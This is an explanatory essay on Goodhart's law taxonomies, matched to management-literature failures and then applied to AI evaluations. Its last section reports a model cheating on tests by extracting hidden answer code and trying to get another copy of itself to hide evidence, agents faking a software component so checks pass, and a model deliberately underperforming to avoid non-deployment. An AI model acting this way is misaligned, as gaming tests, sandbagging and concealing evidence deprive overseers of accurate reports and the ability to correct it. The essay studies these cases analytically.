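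The distinction is still worth making because the remedies differ. In the first case, the teacher could keep a private copy of the original marks. In the second, the head teacher needs someone else to mark the quiz. But who changed the marks and how the change broke the measure are separate questions, and a single list of four categories cannot record both answers.

Later writers have tried to separate the two. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024), a project for a Stanford course, keeps the regressional and extremal mechanisms and divides the causal one into tampering, where the agent changes the causal structure, and generalisation, where outside changes alter it. Each mechanism can be naive, arising from honest optimisation, or adversarial. This scheme is tidier, but it defines an adversary as someone whose goal is negatively correlated with the true one. The teacher who wants to keep her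 job need not want her pupils to learn less, so on a strict reading she is not an adversary, though she hardly fits the naive category either.

*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* met the same difficulty when it matched the four Goodhart categories to a separate classification of AI safety problems. It could not give the adversarial category a fixed place, because an adversary can exploit any difference between goal and proxy.

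Manheim himself later split the failures into two lists. *Multiparty Dynamics* first names four that need only a single agent. It reaches four by counting the two extremal versions separately and leaving out the adversarial category. It then lists five that arise when agents interact: accidental steering, coordination failures, adversarial misalignment, feeding another agent false or filtered information, and taking over its goal. The original adversarial category did not cover accidental steering, which needs no adversary. Suppose a measure tracks the goal up to 100 and three agents each push it up by 40. None of them would cross the limit alone, but together they reach 120.

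### Objections to the scheme

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online essay on Garrabrant's original version, objects that the scheme defines regressional and extremal failure (and perhaps causal) in statistical terms but adversarial failure in terms of agents. This mix makes it hard to show that the categories are mutually exclusive or that together they cover everything. The essay accepts that this may be the best anyone can realistically do.

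The essay also finds the adversarial category too broad, and suggests dividing it by how the measurer got the incentive wrong. An incentive may be wrong at only one point, as in a tax that takes 10 per cent of all income from anyone earning up to $50,000 and 15 per cent of all income from anyone earning more. A person who earns exactly $50,000 keeps $45,000, while someone who earns one dollar more keeps about $42,501. Another possible class is corrupted information. Executives at the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose bonuses depended on reported earnings, inflated their accounts and also made decisions that favoured short-term gains. The essay raises the question of whether such cases belong in the same class as an agent that deceives its principal. Smith's behavioural list would separate the two kinds of conduct that the adversarial category groups together, classing the inflated accounts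 as misrepresentation and the short-term decisions as myopia.

Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had said the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He also argued that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. He thus answers the complaint about breadth by no longer treating the adversarial category as parallel to the other three.

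The essay's remaining objection is that regressional failure is not Goodhart's law. Choosing basketball players by height alone would miss the best player, who is only 6 feet 3, but a seven-footer would still be better on average than someone a foot shorter. The measure was imperfect before anyone used it for selection and is no worse afterwards. The essay therefore suggests either dropping the category or widening the definition of the law, and favours keeping the name for failures that go beyond the error expected from an imperfect measure.

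The entrance test supports this. Each extra point on the test goes with an extra 0.8 points of ability, on average, among top scorers as well as average ones. The correlation between score and ability falls from 0.89 among all candidates to about 0.64 among the top tenth, but this is because the top candidates' scores vary less. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires the relationship to collapse, so it is doubtful that their simplest model meets it.

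However, that model assumes normally distributed noise. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* treats optimisation as selecting for the sum of the goal and an independent error. It finds that a measurer can optimise as hard as she likes if very large errors are extremely rare, but should hold back if they are more common, as with heavy-tailed error.

Suppose 10,000 candidates have an average ability of 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The test measures ability exactly, except that clerical errors add 100 points to one score in a thousand. If the ministry takes the top 1,000 candidates, their average ability is about 67. If it takes only the top ten, it gets the ten whose scores were wrong, and their average ability is 50. The stricter selection loses the whole gain in ability, even though nobody intervened or cheated.

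El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the law depends heavily on how common large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are, and that optimising the measure can even harm the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three outcomes: a benign one in which optimisation keeps helping, a weak one in which it becomes useless, and a strong one in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*, observe that this formalisation describes what happens to the goal instead of sorting variants of the law. It also suggests, in answer to the essay's objection, that noise alone can produce a real Goodhart failure, but not the well-behaved noise in Manheim and Garrabrant's model.

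### The four tests

Neither kind of classification separates its classes very well. Researchers put the "hello nurse" under tunnel vision in one report and under measure fixation in another. People who use the mechanisms also disagree about them, even though the mechanisms have formal models that should make them more precise. *Classifying specification problems* leaves it unclear where regressional failure ends and extremal failure begins. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a preprint on AI systems that promise to follow a procedure and then don't, uses "regressional" for a correlation that breaks at the optimum, which does not happen in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, explains the noise in regressional failure as a direct effect of the intervention on the measure, which sounds more like Manheim and Garrabrant's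 causal category.

The scheme Mateusz presents there, based on a collaborator's ideas, sorts failures only by what the measurer got wrong: which things affect which, the form of the effect, or the random part. It treats an adversary as just one way the world can change after the measurer has learned about the world. This removes the mixture of principles, but it also hides that somebody is working against the measurer, which a manager would probably want to know.

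A list of behaviours can always grow, as Smith's eight consequences grew into Li and Evans's 48. A list of mechanisms is shorter because each entry covers many behaviours. Manheim describes both his single-agent and multi-agent lists as complete, but he offers no proof, and in an earlier draft of the multi-agent list he had only hoped that it was exhaustive. He also sets aside some failures, such as when a system predicts more crime in a district and the extra police sent there find more crime, which seems to confirm the prediction. And because a Goodhart effect is the collapse of a relationship, the scheme is of little use for a measure that never tracked its goal.

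Behaviour is usually easier to observe than mechanism. An inspector can time an interview, although she may not be able to tell a false record from a careless one. Identifying a mechanism requires knowing how the measure and the goal were related before people came under pressure to improve the measure, and what caused what. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart* warns that even randomised trials reveal causes poorly unless researchers test every combination of factors.

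Mechanisms are more useful for choosing a remedy, if the measurer can identify them. For regressional error, the ministry can expect less from high scorers and look for a more accurate test. For extremal failure, Manheim recommends moving slowly and checking results independently, especially outside the familiar range. He doubts that such caution helps with causal failure, because the measurer would use the same mistaken picture of causes to judge which steps are cautious. If an agent with other goals is responsible, the ministry also has to consider that agent's incentives and who controls the records.

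The ministry with the hurried interviews could find out more by lowering the requirement to forty at a few centres chosen at random. If placements recover there, the interviews had become too short. If placements stay the same, the number of interviews probably never mattered.

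## Matching the older lists to the four Goodhart categories

Nobody seems to have published an item-by-item match between the management lists and the four Goodhart categories. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) comes close, summarising both the four categories and Bevan and Hood's ratchet, threshold and output-distortion effects, but in separate parts and without connecting them. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) collects examples from many fields, including Kerr's article, Merton's officials and Campbell's law. It identifies the goal, proxy and people involved in each, but treats them all as one phenomenon, "proxy failure".

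In his original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant wrote that the failure is adversarial when people learn which metric someone is using to choose between them and then game it. If so, most of the failures that management writers described belong in the adversarial category. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* proposes sorting known examples into Garrabrant's categories, either to test the categories or to find better ones.

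### Assigning the items

The assignments below are new, and some are open to dispute. They depend on four questions:

1. Did the measure track the goal before anyone tried to raise it? If not, there was no relationship to collapse, and Manheim and Garrabrant would not call the failure a Goodhart effect.
2. Did trying to raise the measure do the damage?
3. Did the measured party cause the failure while pursuing goals of its own? If so, the failure is adversarial.
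4. How did the link break? Selecting on an error already in the measure is regressional, moving into unfamiliar conditions is extremal, and changing the measure or the causes behind it is causal.

Adversarial failures can work through any of the other three mechanisms, so the table gives the mechanism in brackets.

| Older item | Category | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Several measures without weights | None | There is no single measure to raise |
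| Composite with badly chosen weights | Adversarial (extremal or causal) | The adviser changes her mix of work until a higher score means fewer placements |
| Kerr's folly, where A used to go with B | Adversarial (extremal or causal) | People do more of A and let B slip |
| Kerr's folly, where A never went with B | None | There was no relationship to collapse |
| Tunnel vision, output distortion, Austin's shift of effort, reallocation, alignment | Adversarial (extremal or causal) | Effort leaves unmeasured work that used to rise with the measure |
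| Measure fixation | Adversarial (causal) | Staff find a way to raise the measure that bypasses the goal |
| Myopia | Adversarial (extremal or causal) | Effort leaves work whose results come later |
| Misrepresentation, including altered test answers | Adversarial (causal) | Staff change the record and nothing else |
| Cream-skimming | Adversarial (regressional) | Staff select on the part of the result that their work did not cause |
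| Choosing the day a trainee leaves | Adversarial (causal or regressional) | Staff choose the most flattering of several true figures |
| Coaching | Adversarial (causal) | Pupils gain a second way to reach the right answer |
| Misinterpretation, including Mandelbrot disease | Regressional | The measurer selects on a figure that partly reflects something else |
| Ranking luck as merit | Regressional | The measurer selects on luck |
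| Positive learning | Regressional, on a literal reading | Real differences shrink, so luck decides more of the ranking |
| Lowering a pass mark | Causal | The measurer changes the measure directly |
| Ratchet effect (Smith's "gaming") | None | Managers hold the measure down |
| Threshold effect | None | Effort stops at the target, and the figures show it |
| Suboptimisation | None | Each local measure can still track its local goal |
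| Ossification | None | The world changes and the measure does not |
| Pangloss disease | None | Nobody measures anything |

Of the 20 rows, nine are adversarial, three are regressional, one is causal and seven fit none of the categories. None is purely extremal. These counts depend on how one groups the items. For example, giving each of the five names in the tunnel-vision row its own row would raise the adversarial total to 13. Ridgway's class of single measures has no row because its five cases failed in different ways.

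### Failures that come from selection

Ranking luck as merit is the easiest item to place. It belongs in the regressional category because a job centre's published rate is its underlying rate plus luck. Garrabrant's remedy is to choose with one proxy and then estimate how good the choice was with another whose error is independent. For example, a ministry could pick its best centre using this year's figures and use next year's to judge how good that centre is.

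Positive learning is odder, because a definition based on correlation can count this kind of success as a failure. In the earlier example, the weak centres improved and the correlation between published and underlying rates fell from about 0.89 to 0.71. If the ministry's pressure made them improve, then optimisation weakened the statistical relationship, much as Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires, even though the clients were better off.

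Cream-skimming has the same arithmetic as ranking, because a centre that selects for high outcomes also selects for what trainees would have achieved anyway. However, a case worker can see much of that part of the outcome in advance, so it isn't random noise. It may also be negatively correlated with the goal, as in the invented example of the recently employed applicants. In the simple regressional model, by contrast, high scorers are still better than average on the goal.

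Choosing the day a trainee leaves looks like manipulating the measure, because the date changes the figure but not her employment, although every figure the centre could have reported was true. Suppose a trainee has an independent 50 per cent chance of being in work at each of three monthly checks, and the centre may report any one of them. The chance that at least one is favourable is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. The gain would be smaller in practice because jobs usually last longer than a month, but the centre would still be exploiting the same kind of luck that misleads readers of league tables.

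### Raising the measure by another route

Measure fixation is easier to recognise as causal. Manheim describes a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking them. Pupils then ask questions that don't help anyone learn. Questions had been a sign of interest, but the marks gave pupils another reason to ask them, which the teacher had not considered. Similarly, the "hello nurse" gave a hospital another way to meet its five-minute target.

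Koretz's single class of coaching includes cases that differ in how, or whether, they break the link between a score and what it is meant to measure. A pupil who memorises the sides of two triangles has a new way to answer a question about Pythagoras's theorem, so her case resembles the pointless questions. A pupil who learns general test-taking skills fits Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a shared cause. Some coaching makes a score more accurate, which is not a failure.

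### Is tunnel vision extremal or causal?

Tunnel vision is adversarial in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense even if everyone is honest. For example, Austin's adviser deceives no one when she weighs her bonus against her own preferences about how to work, but she still fits their description of a cobra effect.

The mechanism is harder to determine. Suppose advisers at first differ only in energy, and each splits her effort equally between interviews and vacancy work. As in the earlier example, the value to clients is the product of the two efforts.

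| Adviser | Interviewing (measured) | Vacancy work | Value to clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low energy, no reward | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Average, no reward | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| High energy, no reward | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Average, reward of 0.36 | 5 | 3.2 | 16 |
| Average, reward of 0.72 | 6 | 2.4 | 14.4 |

Without a reward, interviewing predicts value perfectly. An official might therefore pay the average adviser enough to do 5 units of interviewing and expect a value of 25, but he would get 16. Five units was within the range he had already seen, so the measure had not reached an extreme value. By Garrabrant's test, a causal failure disappears when the measurer only picks cases with a high measure and does nothing to produce them. Picking the energetic adviser would have worked here, so on both grounds the failure looks causal.

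There is also a good argument for calling it extremal. Manheim and Garrabrant define that category by the state of the whole system, and nobody had seen an adviser combine 5 units of interviewing with 3.2 of vacancy work. Manheim later described one kind of extremal failure as leaving out factors that dominate a system's behaviour after optimisation, and vacancy work fits the description of such a factor well. *Take Goodhart Seriously* likewise argues that when a proxy omits features that matter to the goal, further optimisation sacrifices more and more of them for small gains in the proxy.

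The two readings differ over whether "unfamiliar" refers only to the measure or to everything the adviser does. Under either reading, a weaker reward would limit the damage, and a usable measure of vacancy work would help more.

Composite scores raise the same problem, because a score can track placements across busy and slack weeks but stop tracking them when the adviser changes her mix of work. Myopia raises it too, except that the neglected work pays off later. But if early results never predicted later ones, as may have been true in job training, there was no link between them to break.

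### What the adversarial category leaves out

The measured party gains from a better figure in all nine adversarial items, so some remedies apply to most of them. Garrabrant suggests not telling employees which metrics their employer uses to evaluate them. Manheim adds choosing metrics at random or after the work is done, though he acknowledges that such methods raise concerns about fairness and transparency.

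Other remedies work for only some of the nine failures. Audits help with misrepresentation but not with tunnel vision, and adjusting a standard for client mix helps only with cream-skimming. A manager who knows only that a failure is adversarial can't tell which remedy to use.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a paper on AI agents, offers a way to divide the category. It distinguishes a "Goodhart regime", in which an agent moves effort towards what the principal evaluates but leaves the evaluation intact, from a "Campbell regime", in which the agent degrades the evaluation. Measuring more of the work helps in the Goodhart regime. In the Campbell regime it may be self-defeating, because a capable agent can damage the evaluation faster than the principal can improve it. The paper presents this part of its argument as conjecture.

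The division fits the older lists fairly well. Like Smith's list, it separates tunnel vision from misrepresentation, and it also gives a reason why the difference matters. The names fit less well, because Campbell wrote about both the corruption of indicators and the distortion of the work, and nobody in Goodhart's example was moving effort towards a measured task.

Classifying failures by mechanism also shows connections that are missing from the behavioural lists. League tables, cream-skimming and convenient leaving dates appear in different literatures, but all three involve selecting on a part of the figure that is not the goal. A ministry that eliminated cream-skimming would still overrate its top job centre because some of that centre's lead would be luck, and this error would not appear on any list of staff misconduct.

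### The category without a management name

Three of the four categories have familiar names outside AI safety. Garrabrant lists regression to the mean and the winner's curse as examples of regressional failure. He thinks people who say "correlation does not imply causation" are usually warning of causal failure. Managers use the word "gaming" for most adversarial failure.

Extremal failure has no established name in management. "Diminishing returns" describes the shape of some of the curves involved, but not the mistake of extending a straight line beyond the data. Statisticians call one form of this mistake out-of-sample prediction. Austin came close to identifying this category when he showed that a weak reward could help and a strong one could do harm, but he called the result "dysfunction" regardless of its cause.

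This is probably because the older writers recorded what people did. To recognise an extremal failure, someone must also know the range over which the measure used to work. If a ministry has only seen advisers hold 10 to 30 interviews a week, it should ask whether anyone has done useful work at 80 a week before demanding that many, but none of the older lists would prompt it to do so.

Goodhart's own case is hard to place in the four categories. Garrabrant considers adversarial failure the primary mechanism behind the original law. But the commercial banks gained nothing from a higher figure for £M3, and the Bank of England's own policy change altered how they behaved, so the failure looks more causal than adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed.

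### Why seven items do not fit

The ratchet effect can occur even with a perfect measure. If the planners in the earlier example wanted units and counted units, their measure matched their goal, but the country still lost the 15 units that the factory director held back. The online essay *goodhart as epistemologist* interprets Goodhart's law as advice to target the thing one cares about, as central banks now do with inflation, but warns that gaming is a much wider problem that this advice does not remove.

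The same is true of threshold effects. When a strong job centre lets its placements fall to the target, the count of placements is still correct. The problem is that the centre gets no reward for exceeding the target, so a more accurate count would not help.

In Kerr's university example, the university pays for research and also hopes for good teaching, but nobody uses a professor's publications to estimate how well she teaches. If publications never indicated good teaching, rewarding them cannot have destroyed the connection. The insurance clerks differ because complaints may well have been a fair guide to their accuracy before the clerks learned to avoid complaints by paying generously.

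Suboptimisation and unweighted lists of measures are hard to match to the four categories for another reason. Manheim and Garrabrant assume one measurer with one goal, G. They mention that multiple metrics follow "similar dynamics", but the officials in Milwaukee who disagreed about playgrounds and green space had no agreed G. A benefit office that resists new technology may serve its local goal well while the wider organisation suffers.

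Manheim later acknowledged this gap. He listed four causes of failure: unsuitable data, imperfect correlation, misuse of correlations in ways that create perverse incentives, and goals that are unknown, incoherent or in conflict. He wrote that Goodhart and Campbell assumed the goal is understood and coherent, and that the first three causes rest on the same assumption. If a committee's members want incompatible things, there may be no metric that correlates positively with all their goals. The members need to settle their disagreement, or at least compromise, before anyone chooses a metric.

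### Could the four categories cover them after all?

A defender of the four categories could reply that planners in the ratchet case use this year's output as an estimate of what a factory can produce. Before they based targets on it, output would have been a reasonable guide, because factories with more capacity generally made more. Once targets depended on it, factories with different capacities might report the same output. The statistical relationship between capacity and output would then have collapsed because planners used it for control, which is almost exactly what Goodhart described.

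Manheim describes a poker tactic called "slow play", in which a player with a strong hand bets less than it is worth to draw other players into committing more money later. The tactic depends on a later round of betting, just as the ratchet effect depends on there being a next year. Manheim uses it to illustrate how players must model one another. His later list of failures between agents includes feeding another agent filtered information, which might cover holding back output.

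This reply is largely right about the planners' information, and it is a good reason to count the ratchet effect under Goodhart's original wording. It is a weaker reason to place the effect in the four categories, because it changes both the measure and the goal. The 15 missing units were a loss of output, which the planners could count accurately. The factory needed a target that did not depend on its own past results. Someone who thought the measure had failed might instead look for a better way to count units.

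The defender has a stronger claim to some threshold effects, because *Some Comments* suggests putting incentives that are wrong at only one point under the adversarial category. Suppose a government sees only the share of pupils above a pass mark. That share may once have been a fair guide to how well pupils in general were doing, but it becomes a worse one when teachers concentrate on pupils just below the mark. That is a Goodhart effect, so in that case the threshold row should move to the adversarial group. If the government can see every pupil's score, it can see who improved, and the only problem is the reward.

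Ossification is harder to match to the four categories. In Smith's example, advances in medicine would have made the measure of day-case surgery obsolete even if nobody had been trying to raise it. One could say that the measure failed through a change of regime, as in extremal failure, but those advances caused the change.

John and colleagues offer the widest account. They argue that rewarding or selecting by an imperfect proxy tends to push the proxy away from the goal. This can happen without anyone intending it, the divergence may be only partial, and other forces can limit it. Their examples include Kerr's article. But they define a proxy as something the measurer uses to approximate the goal, and Kerr's university does not use research that way. Their account also covers only imperfect proxies, so it gives no reason to expect problems in a factory where planners count exactly what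 they want.

Garrabrant and Manheim never offered the four categories as a complete list of measurement failures, so none of this refutes them. Manheim's later list excludes failures that do not directly involve over-optimising a metric, which he calls "more basic failures of system design". That description fits a university that hopes for good teaching but rewards research. It fits the ratchet effect less well, because planners with an exact measure and a sensible goal can still run into it as soon as they base new targets on past performance.

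## Do the management categories describe AI systems?

In 2020 Thomas and Uminsky applied the social-science literature on metrics, including Bevan and Hood's work on English hospitals, to AI. Training a neural network means adjusting it until it scores well on a chosen measure, so the measure is a target from the start. Thomas and Uminsky thought AI might be "even too efficient" at reaching such targets.

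Most of Thomas and Uminsky's examples, however, are about people. Software that grades American school essays gives high marks for long sentences and sophisticated words, so computer-generated gibberish scores well. YouTube treated viewing time as a sign that viewers were happy. According to a former YouTube engineer, this favoured conspiracy theories, because people who distrust other media keep watching. Thomas and Uminsky mostly set aside reward hacking, in which an AI system itself finds an unintended way to score well. They mainly recommended using several metrics, which Ridgway had doubted would work.

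There is now much better evidence about the systems themselves, most of it from tests of AI agents that write software.

### Satisfying the scorer

Measure fixation is easy to find in AI systems. In June 2026 the testing organisation METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the number of hours a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer.

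METR's estimate depends heavily on how it scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do honestly, and counting it as success may overstate it. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

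Another test shows how much the two assumptions can differ. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model copied published solutions on 351 of the coding tasks it had solved. When they blocked the source of those solutions, the model still solved 237 of the 351 tasks, or about two thirds. Counting every copied solution as a failure would therefore apparently have understated its ability. The proportion may be quite different for GPT-5.6 Sol.

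Some agents did something closer to misrepresentation when they faked a software component they could not download. Their work passed when Dan and colleagues graded it in the agents' own workspaces but failed in a clean one.

AI systems also show signs of output distortion. In March, METR (2026) reported that software maintainers would reject many code changes that pass a benchmark's automatic tests. Maintainers may care about qualities that the tests ignore, such as how easy the code is to read. However, an agent might neglect those qualities because it lacks the skill, rather than because its training rewarded passing tests.

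### Faulty tests

A measurer can make mistakes whether it is measuring people or machines. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, has 500 problems from real software projects. An agent reads a bug description and writes a patch (a change to the code), and hidden tests check whether the patch works. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

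*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name missing from the problem description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

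OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. By then the best models were passing 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If both figures are right, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. This is possible because some tests were so incomplete that unfinished work could pass.

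The first audit was likely to miss errors of that kind, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had failed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) looked for tests that were too lenient and strengthened them for 251 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches, and all of the top 30 agents changed rank. OpenAI also reported that its own models had seen some of the answers in training, so it was not simply looking for excuses.

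Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. They accepted a rewritten instruction only after a second engineer had solved the task from the new text alone. They give figures for 27 rewritten tasks, including 18 that no system they tried had solved before. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18, so the old scores had understated their ability. The best system solves 99.4 per cent of the repaired set, and Dan and colleagues warn that small differences between the top scores no longer reflect ability.

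Older problems with chance and composite scores also recur in AI benchmarks. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined three tests of whether agents can make software run faster. The researchers ran the official solutions repeatedly on four cloud machines. In one benchmark, only 11 of 140 tasks gave a valid result every time. In another, ten tasks carried between 58.5 and 82.8 per cent of the weight in the overall score. A similar weighting problem let interviews dominate the employment adviser's week.

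### Scores on familiar problems

AI test scores can also be inflated, as school test scores can, because a model may have seen the test questions in training. OpenAI found that every model it examined, including one each from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original solution or exact wording of some problems in SWE-bench Verified. Remembering the answer can also let a model pass a faulty test that would be unfair to other models. One of OpenAI's models solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in at least one case it used its memory of the software's later release notes.

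Researchers can check AI systems' scores for inflation much as they use audit tests to check scores in schools. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares results on 89 coding tasks with results on slightly changed versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8 to 68.0. Some of the fall may be because the changes made the tasks harder.

Models benefit less from memory when problems are entirely new, but new problems are harder to compare with old ones. DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, according to Epoch AI. VentureBeat reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 39 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro but none of DeepSWE. The best model in that comparison solved only 70 per cent of DeepSWE, so the benchmark's difficulty probably explains part of Haiku's lower score. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback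 for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) raises a similar caution about its lower scores on new problems, most of which came from less popular software projects.

A third method is to remove credit for questions the model has memorised. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out 85 per cent of the questions in one test, with answers, although the researchers had not shown it the questions. Its average score across 20 benchmarks was 85.2, the highest of four models. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. This correction is too harsh, because a model may also be able to solve a problem it has memorised. On one coding test the correction cut the score from 100 to under 4. But two of the other models lost less than two points on average, so the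 ranking depends on which models had seen the questions.

Some good scores do not come from memory. *SWE Atlas* (2026) finds that agents' successful solutions to its own coding tasks bear little resemblance to the official ones. This is evidence against word-for-word copying, though the models could still have learned something useful from seeing the problems.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists ways test questions get into training data. Developers may collect them by accident along with the rest of the web, or include them on purpose to climb a leaderboard. A developer who includes them on purpose resembles a teacher who gives pupils the answers. None of Koretz's seven teacher responses closely matches accidental collection. In both cases the model is more like the pupil than the teacher, and any motive to inflate the score is the developer's.

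### Holding back

The evidence for a ratchet effect is much weaker. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a study in which a model did worse at mathematics after researchers told it that a high score would prevent its deployment. The model's written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. But the researchers had also given the model a goal, so the result does not show that models would underperform without one. The paper compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to find language in apes, and warns against reading human motives into such behaviour.

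*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) gives another reason for caution. When researchers told small models to do badly on multiple-choice questions, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A low score produced this way does not show that a model knew the answers and hid them.

A model that holds back to avoid an unwelcome consequence resembles Nove's Soviet director, but it is not trying to keep its target easy, because neither study involved a target that would rise after a good result.

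### Motives, pressure and norms

Kerr and Austin explained measurement failures by what people want, but a trained system may have no career to protect and no reason to hide anything. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes that an incentive affects an AI agent only if it enters the agent's decision problem. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the economic theory of principals and agents helps explain problems such as an agent knowing more than its user. But he doubts that the usual solutions (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret.

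*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* defends the economic approach without assuming that AI systems have motives. A system only has to behave as if it were pursuing a mixture of its score and its designer's real aim. Suppose an answer has two equally important qualities, each of which grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The scorer measures only one of them and gives it the same weight as the designer does. A system that ignored the score would divide its effort equally. If the score and the designer's aim had equal influence, 80 per cent of the effort would go to the measured quality. If the score had nine tenths of the influence, 99 per cent of the effort would go there, and the answer would be worth about 77 per cent of the best possible one.

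The model assumes that part of the designer's aim already guides the system, much as Austin assumed that his adviser cared about her work. That may be true of a system trained on good examples, but developers cannot assume it is.

Developers can also optimise an AI system far harder than any manager can push an employee. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained small scoring models to imitate a larger one that stood in for human judgement. They then had a language model write many answers and kept the one that a small scorer liked best. As they chose from more answers, the larger scorer's rating first rose and then fell. The gain followed the formula

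gain = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the scorer. The gain is greatest at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. Austin's model shows the same rise and fall, but only because a worker shifts effort between tasks. Here the language model did not change at all, and the harm came from selection alone. Gao and colleagues chose from up to 60,000 answers, whereas no manager can ask an adviser for 60,000 versions of her week and keep the one with the best figures.

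Norms and professional pride restrained some NHS staff from manipulating their figures, but they may not restrain a model. Copies of one model also have largely the same tendencies, so a dishonest habit can appear across many copies at once. Instructions may partly substitute for norms, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

An AI system can conceal misbehaviour even without a human motive. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so, and that OpenAI's records included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this, but would worry more about a later model that seemed to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

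### How far the comparison helps

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that human examples make reward hacking easier to understand. A company that makes money by exploiting a gap in the law resembles an AI system that satisfies the wording of its goal while defeating the purpose. This comparison depends on what the company and the system do, so most of the objections about motive don't apply to it. The human categories mislead when people use them to infer a cause or a remedy. Smith thought long careers would make managers less short-sighted, and Mannion and Braithwaite listed low morale among the harms of measurement, but neither idea obviously applies to a model.

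But both may apply to the company that builds the AI system, as may Bevan and Hood's worries about weak auditing. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but also that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Checking can work better on AI systems than on people. Dan and colleagues could rerun a model with the published solutions blocked, but nobody could repeat a hospital's year without its waiting-time target. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium* proposes using the known structure of a scoring model to calculate, before release, which qualities a system will overemphasise or neglect. But its index gives every unmeasured quality the same value, so developers cannot use it to decide which one most needs a new test.
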